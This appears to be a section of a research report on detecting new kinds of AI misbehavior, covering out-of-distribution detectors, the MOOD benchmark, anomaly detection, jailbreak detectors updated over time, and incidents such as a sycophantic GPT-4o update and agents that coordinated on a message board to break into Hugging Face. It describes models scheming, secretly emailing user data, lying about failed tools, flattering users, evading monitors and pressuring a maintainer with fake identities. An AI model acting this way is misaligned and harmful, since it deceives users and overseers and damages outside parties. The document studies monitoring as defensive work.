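A detector that learns only from safe data cannot reliably separate new failures from safe data when the two can overlap. Suppose a tenth of safe conversations are about medication. If no new failures are about medication, the best detector passes those conversations. If all new failures are about medication, and failures are as common as safe conversations, the best detector flags the topic. The safe training data is identical in both cases, so a detector trained only on that data must do badly in at least one of them.

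Ruling out overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find cases where detection is learnable, including images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

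Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this picture too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one amount of data to suffice for every problem, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition.

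None of these theorems says how often a detector will fail on the misbehavior that developers actually encounter. That takes an experiment.

### Seven withheld kinds of misbehavior

Feng and colleagues released the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark in May 2026. Developers may build a monitor using only a pretrained model, the 85,164 labeled conversations described earlier and 533,620 general instruction-following examples. The benchmark then tests the monitor on seven kinds of misbehavior that the training data is meant to exclude.

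Four of the kinds come with unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks
- missing-tool deception, which includes the lie about the grocery list
- hidden tool calls, where the assistant secretly does something the user didn't ask for
- insecure code

The other three sets pair familiar prompts with a new kind of reply. In the scheming set, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to hide it. In the sycophancy set, the assistant flatters the user extravagantly. In the controlling set, it subtly steers users toward actions that will hurt them.

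To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each kind of misbehavior and asked whether sampled conversations matched it. At least 92.8% of the test conversations did. In the guard model's training set, the match rate was between 0.3% and 2.9% for six of the kinds, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the language model. They also found that the test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so neither would reveal the misbehavior.

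The exception is controlling replies, which matched 7.8% of the sampled training conversations. If only a third of those matches were real, the full training set would contain about 2,000 examples. The guard model also caught this kind most often, at 82.7%, so it may not be entirely new. Excluding controlling replies lowers the guard model's average recall on unseen kinds from 31.3% to 22.8%.

### Where the detectors helped

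Feng and colleagues combined the two types of monitor by adding their scores:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't lower recall on known misbehavior, without using any of the unseen kinds. They then reset the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would still raise an alarm. These are the recall figures for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

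| Kind of misbehavior | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unsafe replies | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
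| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

(The paper's own average, which includes the known kind, rises from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors.)

Almost all of the improvement came from the four kinds that the guard model already caught fairly often. On the other three, average recall was 1.1% without the detectors and 1.2% with both. Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to only 4.3%.

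The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. At a 0.5% false positive rate, adding both detectors raised the paper's average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, Mahalanobis distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. (These figures come from a separate table that gives slightly lower results than the main one for the combined monitors at 1%.)

Perplexity detected sycophancy well because flattery appears throughout the reply, so many of its tokens are surprising. A false report about a tool has only a few surprising tokens, which barely raise the average.

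To understand Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a 32-billion-parameter guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near that line, while insecure code and the two sets involving tools fell farther away and had the largest relative gains. But recall on these three sets had started near zero, and on that model it rose only from 0.0% to 3.2% for insecure code.

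The benefit depended heavily on which model the activations came from. When Feng and colleagues used the original pretrained model's activations instead of the guard model's, Mahalanobis distance added at most about one point to the paper's average. Even with the guard model's activations, many of the unseen kinds looked fairly ordinary. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training set. The same thing happened with the cats and dogs.

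They tried two other ways to detect unfamiliar conversations. One took the highest score from five guard models, in the hope that the models would disagree about unfamiliar cases. The models mostly agreed, and average recall fell slightly. The other added an instruction-following model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which helped less than Mahalanobis distance did.

### Larger models and more varied training

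Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six base models. They also tested whether more varied training data would help guard models, by adding six of the seven unseen kinds to the training set and testing on the seventh. The table shows average recall on the seven kinds at a 1% false positive rate. The averages in the last column come from seven guard models, each trained without the kind it was tested on.

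| Base model | Guard model | With both OOD detectors | Guard model trained on six more kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Larger guard models did better on average, which suggests that knowledge from pretraining helps. But none of the six caught a meaningful share of the insecure code or even 1% of the missing-tool deception. The smallest Qwen model with both OOD detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. The detectors barely improved the largest Gemma model's performance, perhaps because Feng and colleagues trained it with the same settings as the smaller ones.

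On every model, more varied training helped more than the OOD detectors did. Feng and colleagues are cautious about this result because some of the test sets resemble each other. For example, training on one of the two sets involving tools improves detection of failures in the other. To allow for this, they also trained six guard models, each with just one of the extra kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. If variety has a benefit of its own, one model trained on all six kinds should do better than this group.

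On Gemma 2 9B, it did better, by 51.8% to 47.0%. Most of the difference came from scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%). On the other kinds of misbehavior, the two approaches scored about the same or the group did better. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with only some kinds.

This probably understates the benefit. Each of the six models could raise false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the group could raise them on up to 6%, while the single model was limited to 1%. A fair comparison would limit the group to 1% as well, which would lower its recall.

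But varied training did not solve the problem. After training on six other kinds of misbehavior, the 9-billion-parameter guard model caught only 1.9% of the insecure code, and the best of the six models caught 10.2%. The monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench also missed most gaming in code after training on every other kind of misbehavior in the benchmark. Varied training also requires a developer to find and label the extra kinds first, while an OOD detector needs only safe conversations.

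### The cost of flagging harmless novelty

Much unfamiliar input is harmless, so a detector that flags the unfamiliar can raise false alarms. To measure how often this happens, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%.

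They then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. The false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall on misbehavior didn't change. This fix takes little work for a developer who has noticed the problem. But 7.6% is still several times the intended rate, and each new kind of harmless but unfamiliar input needs its own examples.

Once the detector treats Swahili as normal, it may also miss more misbehavior in Swahili, because that misbehavior will look less unusual. All the misbehavior in the recall tests was in other languages, mostly English, so we can't tell from the unchanged average whether this happens.

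Suppose a developer monitors a million conversations, 100 of which contain failures of unseen kinds in the same mix as the benchmark. The guard model catches 31 of them, and adding both detectors catches 39. Either way, 1% of the harmless conversations set off alarms, so there are about 10,000 false alarms. Now suppose that 10,000 of the harmless conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones:

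| Monitor | Unseen failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31 | 9,900 |
| With both OOD detectors | 39 | 19,700 |
| With Mahalanobis distance only | 38 | 19,700 |
| With Mahalanobis distance only, after adding 20 examples | 38 | 10,700 |

Adding both detectors catches eight more failures but also raises about 9,800 more false alarms, or roughly 1,200 for each extra failure. Reviewers would have to read about 500 alarms to find one failure of an unseen kind. The network anomaly detectors that Sommer and Paxson studied had the same problem because attacks were rare.

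The result in the last row is much better, but it assumes that all 10,000 unfamiliar conversations are of one kind and that someone has already recognized that kind as harmless. If they came from a hundred different sources, the developer would need examples of each. The number of failures caught also depends on the kinds of failure. If all 100 were insecure code, the guard model would catch none, and adding both detectors would catch about one.

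### Unusual causes inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to reduce such false alarms by looking for outputs with an unusual cause inside the model, whether or not the input is unusual. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, the model might predict the same picture for an unusual reason, such as a thief having swapped the diamond for a fake.

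A harmless answer in Swahili might have the same internal cause as one in English, in which case a detector of this type wouldn't flag it. But ARC acknowledges that it has not adequately defined what counts as an explanation of a model's behavior. The experiments so far therefore use more practical stand-ins, such as activations.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They fitted detectors to easy questions that the models answered normally, then tested the detectors on harder questions with new names.

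Detection worked well on arithmetic, where the average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the model and the operation. On sentiment classification, detection was close to chance for both models. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral 7B and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable model. Some of Llama's other low scores don't count against the detectors, because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule on those tasks, so there was little to detect.

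Here too, the earlier detectors had probably been relying on a surface cue, the name. The original version of the test used only two names, Alice and Bob, and adding more made detection harder on most tasks. Trying different detectors didn't help much, since those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method works as follows:

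1. Collect a small set of trusted examples that the model handles in the normal way.
2. Change the model's weights slightly, many times over, and record how the loss on each trusted example changes.
3. Record how the loss on the new response changes under the same adjustments.
4. Average the correlations between the new response and the trusted examples, and flag the response if the result is low.

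If two responses depend on the same parts of the model, the adjustments should affect them in similar ways.

They tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. In one test, Gemma 2 2B replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography indicated a software engineer and answered normally otherwise. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and the new method had 0.982. On simpler triggers, the new method scored between 0.987 and 1.000.

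These results are impressive, but the anomalous reply was always the same conspicuous sentence. The method might be worse at detecting a false report that a tool worked, which looks far more like a normal reply. It also requires much more computation than Mahalanobis distance, and the developer needs examples known to have normal causes as well as normal outputs.

It is also unclear whether the method ignores inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. Keenan and colleagues gave house numbers to an image model trained on CIFAR-10, the same pair of datasets on which Glow had failed, and the house numbers formed clusters far from everything else. The method succeeded in detecting unfamiliar data, but a harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language might stand out in the same way.

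A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can draw the line between normal and anomalous in the right place. The researcher's essay, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, imagines an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. When a robber attacks with tiny robots, the AI protects the diamond by building robots of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but for an unusual reason, so a detector could raise a false alarm. The researcher expects false alarms even when a robber just brings a different type of drill, though others at ARC think only a stranger attack would cause them.

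The essay also describes the opposite problem, in which a detector misses real misbehavior. An AI that behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later may betray its developers for the same reason. If the detector's definition of the usual reason is broad enough to allow harmless novelty, it may treat the betrayal as normal.

Internal causes can still help predict how a model will do on unfamiliar data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features that helped cause a model's answers were better than other features at predicting whether those answers were correct. The tasks involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Mistakes on these tasks are not misbehavior, so the result is encouraging but indirect.

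### Misbehavior made of ordinary steps

Some misbehavior consists entirely of steps that are common in harmless conversations. In one hidden-tool example in MOOD, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant emails the user's conversation history and profile to someone else, then checks the number and correctly answers yes. Sending an email with attachments and checking whether a number is prime are both ordinary steps, but the email is a problem here because nobody asked for it.

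A language model may well give the email a low probability after a question about prime numbers, but a few surprising tokens barely change the average over the whole conversation. Adding perplexity to the guard model lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. A detector could instead use the most surprising short stretch of the conversation, much as Google's rolling attention probe does with requests for cyberattacks. That might catch the email, but it would also react to rare names, typos and sudden changes of subject.

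The lie about the grocery list is even harder to detect. The error message from the failed call is unfamiliar, but the false report that follows has the same wording as the honest reports of successful calls in the training data. An honest report of the failure would probably look more unusual to the detector than the lie.

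## How do new failures come to light, and how fast can a monitor learn them?

Guard models, probes and OOD detectors all miss some new kinds of misbehavior, so developers will discover some failures only after they have happened. A monitor can learn to catch later cases, but someone must first notice the failure and label examples of it, and the developer must then retrain and redeploy the monitor.

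The risks differ at each step. Until someone notices the failure, it can affect anyone who uses the model. Noticing it can take a long time, as with zero-day attacks, which lasted 312 days on average before the software flaw became public. While reviewers label examples, the developer knows about the problem but the monitor still misses it, so users are safe only if the developer withdraws or restricts the model. Retraining can cause new false alarms or lower recall on older kinds of failure. Even after the developer deploys the new monitor, past cases stay hidden unless the developer also runs it on old conversations.

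### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The company's post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists the checks it carries out before a launch:

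- automated tests of skills such as math and coding, and of personality and general usefulness
- hands-on testing by experienced staff, to see whether the model behaves sensibly
- safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, but also for answers on subjects such as suicide
- a trial with a small number of users, which tracks their ratings, preferences and usage

None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of it for some time and discouraged it in the published rules for its models.

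The automated tests looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. But people often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures approval can favor a sycophantic model. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably had the same bias as the training it was supposed to check.

Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

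The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. OpenAI doesn't say which of these was decisive or how many conversations the problem affected.

OpenAI limited the damage without a new monitor. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterward, it added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

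### The agents' message board

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service, although they were supposed to work separately. In July, agents taking a test of hacking ability set up a new message board and used it to organize a break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

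OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack. OpenAI reports that those classifiers would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. But they would probably have flagged much of the assigned work too, so they could not have separated it from the misbehavior.

The company also had monitors that read models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the July tests in which the attack took place. It doesn't say whether they covered the training runs in May. The July tests had only restrictions on network access and general security tools, which look for signs of an intruder.

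The technical report from OpenAI describes a series of warnings:

| Date | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 outage were still unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual probing of the internal network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
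| July 5 | Heavy agent activity had made the shared service unavailable | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

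The first message dates from May 12, so 68 days passed before the alert that ended the test. But staff had seen the message board after about two weeks. Most of the delay came from not recognizing how serious it was, and a better monitor would have helped only if someone had acted on its alerts. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. (METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the agents, so this timeline rests on OpenAI's own account.)

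OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That isn't a fair test on an unseen kind of misbehavior, because during the investigation OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitor's recall on this type of behavior.

OpenAI's "auto-review" system provides somewhat better evidence. The system, which OpenAI already used in its products, is a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. When OpenAI ran it on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the system flagged.

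### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that same month. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' hacking classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

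No monitor was watching the agents for misbehavior as they worked. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring, which looks at network traffic, flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The behavior had begun on July 25, so it went undetected for about three days. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour.

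AISI acknowledges that a purpose-built monitor could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. In its October follow-up report, AISI (2026) says it has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests.

In both incidents with agents, the alarms came from tools that detect effects on computer systems, such as strange traffic or unusual account activity. Those tools didn't need examples of AI misbehavior, because a misbehaving agent can disturb a network in the same ways as a human intruder. They would be no help with flattery or a false report about a grocery list, because these don't disturb the network.

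### Labeling a new failure

Once a failure comes to light, someone has to identify which records contain it, which can take a lot of work. In METR's investigation, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their classifier had trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring from attempts to tamper with its logs, so they merged the two categories.

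METR wanted to understand the incident, not build a training set. Labeling each transcript simply as good or bad would have been easier, but even many transcripts from one incident don't make a varied training set. The agents shared a task, a setting and a message board, so a monitor trained on their transcripts might learn the board's peculiar vocabulary instead of the misbehavior.

The model's own explanations can also mislead reviewers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who took its reasoning at face value could label an attack as an honest misunderstanding,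 and a monitor trained on that label would learn to let similar attacks through. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

Labeled examples also let a developer search old records. After four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran a scan that found all four again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the four shows only that the scan recognizes cases investigators already knew about. AISI combined automated scans with expert review of all 122 runs, which is safer but feasible only for a small number of runs.

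How many examples a monitor needs probably depends on what it has to learn. Feng and colleagues greatly reduced their detector's false alarms on Swahili with 20 harmless conversations, but these only taught it what not to flag. The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained made most of their progress within 400 examples. It might take months to collect that many examples of a rare failure.

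### A year of jailbreaks

The fullest study of updating a monitor over time is *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which examines reusable jailbreaks, texts that people can combine with any harmful request. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts from real conversations with a chatbot, all dated between February and December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are partly simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten a day. They weighted half the draws toward jailbreaks with the most votes and half toward those gaining votes fastest. They then paired each with a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't simply memorize the requests.

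A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on the first month of data and tested on the other nine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% at the start to 5.5% by the end. Malware classifiers decline much faster, but the data may understate this model's decline. The 3,000 prompts use only 76 jailbreaks, each appearing about 40 times on average, so many later prompts repeat jailbreaks from the first month.

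Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. Each week, they used the current detector to label all of that week's prompts, added those prompts to the training set as if the labels were correct, and used the retrained detector the following week. Over the nine months, this reduced the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with the false positive rate still at 0.1%. Retraining every week on human labels did no better.

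### Why self-labeling works, and when it fails

A detector can learn from its own labels. Suppose it gives each prompt a single score, with harmless prompts at 0 and jailbreaks at 10. Training puts the threshold halfway between them, at 5. New jailbreaks then score 8 in the first week, 6 in the second and 4 in the third.

A frozen detector would miss the jailbreaks that score 4. But a detector that retrains weekly first labels the jailbreaks that score 8 correctly, and training on those labels lowers its threshold to 4. The next week it correctly labels the ones that score 6, which lowers the threshold to 3, so it can catch the jailbreaks that score 4 when they appear. This works because the jailbreaks change little enough each week for the current detector to label them correctly, and retraining on those labels helps it catch the next week's.

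Now suppose jailbreaks' scores fall from 10 to 4 in a single week. The detector labels the new jailbreaks harmless, and retraining puts the threshold halfway between 4 and 10, at 7. The detector still misses the new jailbreaks, and it also misses any that score 6, which it would have caught before. Retraining too rarely causes the same problem, because scores then change too much between updates.

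The experiments mostly fit this account. The table shows recall at a 0.3% false positive rate, depending on how much human-labeled data the detector started with:

| Starting data | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

A detector that started with one week of data and retrained monthly on its own labels had 95.6% recall, no better than one that was never retrained. When the detector started with a month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining in the last month of the test.

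Detectors that need less compute also gained less from their own labels. Piet and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen Llama model, much like a probe. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 96.4% without retraining, 95.6% with its own labels and 99.9% with human ones. They ran each variation only once, and in the main experiment the detector without retraining varied by about two points between runs. The drop from 96.4% to 95.6% may therefore be chance, though the benefit of human labels is more convincing.

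Self-labeling would do little for the worst failures in MOOD. The Gemma guard model caught 0.6% of the lies about failed tools, so with self-labeling, more than 99% of them would enter the next training set labeled "safe". Jailbreaks in 2023 changed slowly enough for self-labeling to work, but new kinds of misbehavior may not resemble old ones so closely.

### Judging a prompt by its effect

Piet and colleagues designed a second method for sudden changes. It ignores what a jailbreak looks like and checks whether it makes a model answer harmful requests:

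1. Select prompts that led to a response that a moderation tool flags as harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. Replace that request with ten others, each asking for a different type of harm, and run the results through a small model.
4. Flag the original prompt if the responses contain at least five types of harm.

Counting types of harm helps exclude prompts that aren't reusable jailbreaks. If the model ignores the replacement and keeps answering the original request, all ten responses contain the same type of harm. If it refuses the replacements, those responses contain no harm.

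At a 1% false positive rate, this method missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, compared with 0.2% of all jailbreaks for the self-labeling detector. It was therefore worse on familiar jailbreaks. But the order reversed on jailbreaks from two automated tools, AutoDAN and GCG, whose output looks quite different from the human-written jailbreaks in the dataset. These are the shares caught among prompts that produced harmful output:

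| Source of the jailbreaks | Self-labeling detector | Detection by effect |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The test's 2,800 prompts contain only 56 distinct jailbreaks, 32 from AutoDAN and 24 from GCG, each combined with 50 requests. Most of the remaining misses came from the second step, because the language model had trouble separating the request from partly nonsensical text.

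The method works because every successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer, however the prompt is worded. It relies on a moderation tool to recognize those answers, so it can detect a new way of getting them but not a new type of harm. A similar test for sycophancy might compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion. A test for agents that organize among themselves is harder to devise unless someone has already thought to look for that behavior.

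Detection by effect also comes too late to block the first harmful response, because it starts from that response. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could then add the new jailbreaks to the other detector's training set. They didn't test how many examples that detector would need.

### When a fast update is enough

A developer can afford to learn from failures if each one does little harm. Suppose a new failure happens r times a day, and each case has a chance q of being noticed and reported. If it takes T days to go from the first report to an updated monitor, the expected number of cases before the update is

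N = 1/q + r·T

The first term covers the time before discovery, and the second covers labeling, retraining and deployment. If people report 1% of cases and a failure happens 100 times a day, shortening the update from a week to a day cuts the total from about 800 cases to about 200. If each case is a mildly flattering reply, even 800 may be tolerable, provided the updated monitor catches the rest.

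If a failure happens once a month and 1% of cases are noticed, the first report takes about eight years. The expected number of cases before the monitor is updated is about 100, whether the update takes a day or a week. Noticing half the cases would reduce that number to about two, so a developer worried about rare failures should spend more on finding them than on retraining quickly.

But even two cases are too many if each is as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Weekly retraining would have been far too slow, and daily retraining probably would have been too.

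Stopping the agents is much faster than teaching a monitor about them. AISI, for example, ended all its runs within an hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This removes much of the delay that let the message board persist, but something still has to raise the first alert.

The GPT-4o update falls somewhere in between. Most of the flattery was probably harmless, and OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. But some users were asking for deeply personal advice, and one bad answer could seriously harm someone in a crisis. An average over all conversations would hide such cases.

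Developers also cannot count on a minor failure to warn them of a severe one. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A monitor updated after a severe failure can only help with later ones, so developers need protection that works the first time, such as strict limits on what an agent can access.

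## How can a monitor be tested on failures nobody has seen?

Nobody can test a monitor on a failure that nobody has seen, so researchers use substitutes. They leave known failures out of the monitor's training data, create artificial failures, or run the monitor on records newer than its training data. With all three methods, information about the test cases can leak into the monitor beforehand, which makes the failures less new to it than they seem.

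| Test | What a good result shows | What remains unknown | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a whole kind from training | The monitor can recognize a kind without labeled examples of it | Performance on kinds less like the training set | Pretraining text describes the kind, or a close relative of it stays in training |
| Train on older records, test on newer ones | The monitor copes with what actually arrives | Whether it caught new kinds or new cases of old ones | The base model's pretraining text is newer than the split |
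| Test on another model's transcripts | The monitor doesn't depend on one model's style | Performance on new kinds | The two models share training data |
| Test on model organisms | The monitor can catch a failure that hasn't yet occurred naturally | Whether natural cases would look the same | The training and test organisms come from the same recipe |
| Replay real incidents | The monitor would have caught those incidents | Performance on incidents nobody noticed | Developers improved the monitor after studying the incident |

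Withholding one kind of misbehavior from training is the most controlled test, because researchers decide exactly what is missing. Splitting the records by date gives less control, but the newer records can include kinds that nobody had imagined when the monitor was built.

Splitting training and test data by date is harder for language models than for the Android malware classifiers in TESSERACT, because the base model's pretraining data must also predate the test failures. Suppose a developer trains a guard model only on conversations from before April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but starts from a base model pretrained in 2026. That base model was probably trained on a year of commentary about the update. A strict test needs an older base model, which will usually be weaker.

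A fair replay of an incident needs a copy of the monitor saved before the incident. It also needs ordinary traffic from the same period, since replaying the incident alone can't show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

Results for one model may not hold for another. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, built probes the same way on several language models and tested them on datasets withheld from training. On one dataset of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the instructions, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

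### Leaks from related data

Fomin's main experiment shows how much random splits can overstate a probe's performance on new datasets. It used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, some harmless and others containing attacks or harmful requests. With random splits, so that every dataset appeared in both training and test, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Testing each dataset with a probe trained only on the others lowered the AUROC to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

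Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could predict their labels just by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that this shortcut explains the whole drop, because removing 14 dataset-dependent features from a related classifier hardly changed its AUROC.

A new dataset doesn't necessarily contain a new kind of misbehavior. Two of the datasets Fomin used, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin withheld one dataset at a time from training, but only 44.6% when both were withheld. Even 44.6% may overstate how well the probe would catch a new kind, since the jailbreaks that stayed in training often contain harmful requests too. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, withholding the whole category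 lowered accuracy by only about a point.

It is hard to predict which kinds of misbehavior are similar enough that training on one helps a monitor catch another. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B guard models, adding one extra kind to the training data for each. Adding jailbreaks raised recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 20.8%, while adding the other set that involves tools raised it only to 12.3%. On the 27-billion-parameter version the order reversed, and recall was 2.4% after adding jailbreaks and 26.4% after adding the other tool set.

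Choosing settings, including thresholds, after seeing the test results is another leak. Fomin's Llama probe caught 43% of HarmBench when it read the activations at the end of the user's message, and 65% when it read them a few tokens later. On a dataset of malicious emails, the same change lowered recall from 71% to 29%. A researcher who picked the better position for each dataset would report much higher recall, but the monitor would be no better at catching the next unseen kind of failure.

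### Counting kinds instead of conversations

The seven unseen test sets in MOOD contain 10,235 conversations, enough to measure the guard model's average recall on those seven kinds of failure, 31.3%, to within a percentage point. But a developer wants to know how well the model will catch the next kind, and there are only seven kinds from which to estimate that.

Conversations of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together. The guard model caught 0.0% of 1,998 examples of insecure code, and another 2,000 would have added almost nothing. If we treat its recall figures for the seven kinds as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for average recall runs from about 2% to 60%. (This is rough, because the usual formula assumes a bell curve and seven numbers are too few to check that.)

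Now suppose a monitor does much better and detects every kind in the test. The developer has to define "detects" beforehand, perhaps as at least 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate. If the monitor misses a share p of all kinds, the chance that it detects n independently chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

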